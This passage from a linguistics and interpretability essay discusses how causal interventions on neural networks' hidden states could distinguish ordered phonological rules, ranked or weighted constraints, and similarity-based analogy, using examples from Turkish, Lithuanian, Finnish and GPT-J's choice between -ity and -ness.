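Successful transfer would be weaker evidence than the table suggests. Both rules apply only if the stem ends in a consonant, so they could use the same variable for the stem's last sound, and a map that picked out this variable would transfer too. A single constraint also probably doesn't explain both rules. Turkish words can't end in *pn*, but the *ns* in *çansı* would be split between two syllables, and Turkish allows similar sequences inside roots, as in *afsun* (spell).

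Baković gives a better case from Lithuanian, which he describes as similar to a conspiracy but not identical to one. The *t* of the prefix *at-* becomes *d* before a voiced consonant, so *at* + *gauti* gives *adgauti* (to get back). If the stem begins with *t* or *d*, a vowel follows the prefix instead, as in *atiduoti* (to give back). The vowel in *atiduoti* is puzzling because *t* and *d* are different consonants.

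A textbook analysis by David Odden inserts the vowel between any two stops made at the same place in the mouth, whether or not they are voiced, and then applies the voicing rule. On a constraint-based account, neighbouring consonants have to agree in voicing, and they must not be identical. *Atduoti* violates the first requirement and *adduoti* the second, so inserting a vowel is the best way out. Both analyses give the attested forms, but they predict different results if we switch off the requirement to agree in voicing:

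| Normal form | Ordered rules, no voicing agreement | Constraints, no voicing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *adgauti* | *atgauti* | *atgauti* |
| *atiduoti* | *atiduoti* | *atduoti* |

The first row checks that the intervention works, and the second distinguishes between the accounts. If the vowel in *atiduoti* disappears, it depended on what voicing agreement would have done without it, and Odden's rules do not allow that dependence. If the vowel stays, the result fits those rules, but it also fits a network that has only learned to write *ati-* before *t* and *d*. Standard Lithuanian spelling does not show voicing agreement in *atgauti*, which is written with a *t*, so the test needs phonemic transcriptions or speech.

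Silfverberg and colleagues trained ten networks on Finnish consonant gradation. In eight of them, at least one number in the hidden state responded to changes in *p*, *t* and *k* alike. This is some evidence for shared variables and against seventeen completely unrelated mechanisms. It doesn't favour constraints over rules, because a rule-based linguist can also describe gradation as one process with one trigger.

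Gradation is also not a clear conspiracy, because it weakens the consonant in some words and strengthens it in others, so the changes do not all avoid the same surface pattern. Its trigger is only partly phonological. Speakers have to know which stems alternate, and a shared number could partly record that. The two networks without a shared number got 94.7% and 96.1% of the words right, about as many as the others, so a network can learn the alternation without one. The researchers did not fit a map on one consonant and test it on another, which would have tested the prediction in the Turkish table more closely.

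### Weak constraints that add up

Unlike the accounts considered so far, which differ in their variables, ranked and weighted constraint accounts can have the same variables and differ only in how they combine them. In a ranking, one violation of a higher constraint outweighs any number of violations of lower ones, whereas with weights, violations of several weak constraints can together outweigh a violation of a strong one.

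Suppose a borrowed word contains an awkward cluster. Candidate *a* keeps the cluster and violates C1. Candidate *b* breaks it up with a vowel, which violates C2 ("insert no vowels"), and this vowel doesn't harmonise with the next one, which violates C3 ("agree in backness"). C1 has weight 3, and C2 and C3 have weight 2 each. In the Maximum Entropy grammars that Nazarov and Pater use, a candidate's probability is proportional to the exponential of minus its weighted violations:

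*p*(*a*) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 0.73

Without C3, *b* has a penalty of only 2, and *p*(*a*) falls to e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻²) = 0.27, so the preferred form changes to *b*. A strict ranking with C1 at the top gives *b* with or without C3, because *a* violates C1.

But one such reversal is not enough to reject every ranking. If C3 ranks above C1, and C1 above C2, the winner also changes from *a* to *b* when C3 is switched off. The experimenter has to switch off C2 as well, in a separate run:

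| Constraints switched off | Weights: *p*(*a*) | C1 highest | C3, then C1, then C2 | C2, then C1, then C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.73 | *b* | *a* | *a* |
| C3 | 0.27 | *b* | *b* | *a* |
| C2 | 0.27 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| C2 and C3 | 0.05 | *b* | *b* | *b* |

Under the weights, *a* wins only if C2 and C3 are both active. No ranking can produce this pattern, because *a* can win only if C2 or C3 ranks above C1, and that constraint alone is then enough for *a* to win.

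Graded probabilities alone can't distinguish between the accounts. A language model's last step turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, as the weighted grammar does, so its output is graded whatever happened in the earlier layers. Graded probabilities can also occur with behaviour that looks like a strict ranking. If C1 had a weight of 10, *p*(*a*) would be 0.002 with C3 and 0.0003 without it, so *b* would be far more probable in both cases.

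More specifically, weighted constraints predict that switching off C3 changes the log odds between *a* and *b* by the same amount whether or not C2 is active. In this example it lowers them by 2 in both cases, from 1 to −1 with the original weights and from −1 to −3 with C2 already off. The experimenter should look for this additivity before the final layers, because a model computes its output scores by adding up contributions from the final hidden state, and some additivity there would follow from the architecture.

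To switch off constraint C3 inside a network, the experimenter would replace its value with the value from a source input in which the inserted vowel does harmonise. This assumes that the network represents violations of C3 separately from everything else. If it doesn't, the swap will fail, and we can't learn anything about weights or rankings from the failure.

### Similar words and frequent words

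The emergent account predicts that some sources will work better than others. In the earlier example, the speaker has stored *kat* and *sap* with *-lar*, and *el* and *ip* with *-ler*. The similarity values are also the same as before (1 for the same last vowel and consonant, 0.5 for the same last vowel only, 0.1 otherwise). With *ev* as the base, each of the following back nouns can be the source. If the network's suffix depends on a two-valued backness feature, all three should have the same effect. If it depends on similarity, the swap transfers the source's own probability of *-lar*.

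| Source | Backness feature | Similarity, each stored word counts once | Similarity, *kat* counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| *at* (horse) | *evlar* | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| *dal* (branch) | *evlar* | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| *kol* (arm) | *evlar* | 0.50 | 0.85 |

None of the stored words has the same vowel as *kol*, so similarity favours neither ending. If *kat* occurs ten times as often and every occurrence counts, *-lar* becomes more likely even for *kol*. A similarity account therefore predicts that the effect of a swap will depend on how many similar words the source has, and perhaps on how frequent they are.

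The table also shows that a similarity-based mechanism can pass a test for a single feature. The similarities of all the contributing stored words combine into one number, the balance between *-lar* and *-ler*. If a network encodes that balance along one direction, distributed alignment search can find the direction and swap the value along it. In a realistic vocabulary, *kol* would have many neighbours with *o*, and nearly every regular back noun would strongly favour *-lar*. Interchange intervention accuracy could then be close to 100% even though the network has no class of back vowels. The odds score is a better measure because accuracy depends only on which suffix is more likely. The experimenter could check whether the odds score rises with the number and frequency of similar words after controlling for the vowel.

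The best evidence so far for analogy in a language model comes from English and only from the model's outputs. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, examines how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Because GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is public, the researchers could train two existing cognitive models on the adjectives and nouns in it. One, the Minimal Generalization Learner, extracts rules and tracks their reliability. The other, the Generalized Context Model, uses similarity to stored examples. Each had two versions, one counting every distinct word once and one counting every occurrence.

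They then invented 50 adjectives for each of four endings and measured how often each cognitive model predicted the same noun as GPT-J, averaging the match rate over twelve prompts.

| Adjective ending | Rules, by word | Rules, by occurrence | Similarity, by word | Similarity, by occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| *-ish* | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
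| *-ive* | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| *-ous* | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The endings *-able* and *-ish* are so regular that all four versions make the same choices, just as the three accounts agree on regular Turkish plurals. Similarity by occurrence does best on the two variable endings. For the invented adjective *pepulative*, for example, the best rule for adjectives in *-tive* gives *-ity*, and most similar words take *-ity* too. But *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text and *manipulativity* only 26 times, so counting occurrences favours *-ness*, which GPT-J also prefers.

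For *-ous*, the similarity model that counts occurrences matches GPT-J's choices significantly better than the other three models. For *-ive*, it is not significantly better than the rule learner that counts occurrences. Even the best model fails to predict about 30% of GPT-J's choices on these endings, although each choice has only two options.

Hofmann and colleagues used real words to test whether GPT-J might still use rules for the regular endings. GPT-J's preferences depended on how often words occurred, even for regular forms, and the researchers conclude that their findings refute the idea that GPT-J uses rules in this task. The frequency effects show that stored words influence regular forms, but for invented words with regular endings, rules and similarity explained GPT-J's preferences equally well. A network that stores the nouns in its training data and applies a rule to new ones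 in *-ish* would fit both results.

None of these experiments intervened on GPT-J's hidden states. An intervention could use an invented adjective in *-ish* as the base and different adjectives in *-ive* as sources. If GPT-J has one variable for the preferred ending of all adjectives in *-ive*, every source should have the same effect. On a similarity account, *pepulative* should push the base less towards *-ity* than an adjective whose closest neighbours have frequent nouns in *-ity*. The measure should again be the odds score, because *-ness* is so much more likely than *-ity* for adjectives like *selfish* that few swaps may make *-ity* the more likely ending.

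### Choices that depend on each other

This form of the test requires a graph without cycles, in which every variable comes before the ones it affects. Rules fit this requirement easily, but constraints fit it less well because they determine all parts of the output together. Beguš writes vowel harmony both as a rule that gives one vowel the value of another and as an optimisation in which the two vowels correspond and share their features. The second version has no obvious direction from cause to effect.

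Suppose a grammar has three constraints, ranked from highest to lowest: vowels agree in backness, the stem keeps its vowels, and the suffix keeps its vowel. For *ev* + *lar*, the best suffix is *-ler* if the stem has a front vowel, and the best stem is *av* if the suffix is *-lar*. Both *evler* and *avlar* are therefore stable, because changing only one vowel in either word would break agreement. To choose *evler*, the grammar has to compare the complete words.

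We can avoid the cycle by giving each complete candidate one variable for its score. The input then determines the scores, which determine the winner. But this graph has no separate variable for an inserted vowel or a deleted *k*, so we had to exclude whole groups of candidates in the predictions for the parallel grammars in the *bebein* table.

Geiger and colleagues also allow causal models with cycles, and show how such a model can arise from a process that has no cycles. Their example is bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. The process has no cycles when each pass is described separately. If we combine all the passes into one variable for each place in the list, these variables depend on each other, and the process settles when the list is in order. If we then keep only the final values, we get a function from unsorted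 lists to sorted ones that no longer includes the individual steps.

Parallel constraints could describe a neural network in the same way. The network runs its layers in order, but it might use them to improve a word until no better candidate is left. Finding *bebekin* in one layer and *bebein* in a later one would therefore not prove that the network applies ordered rules, since *bebekin* could be a temporary step in this search.

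Replacing *bebekin* with *bebekn* in the earlier layer could help to distinguish ordered rules from a search. Under ordered rules, the vowel-insertion step has already passed, so the network should return *bebekn*. If the network is still searching, it should repair the cluster again, either by inserting a vowel or by deleting the *k*. The experimenter would have to repeat this at several layers, because a search also can't make repairs once too few layers remain.
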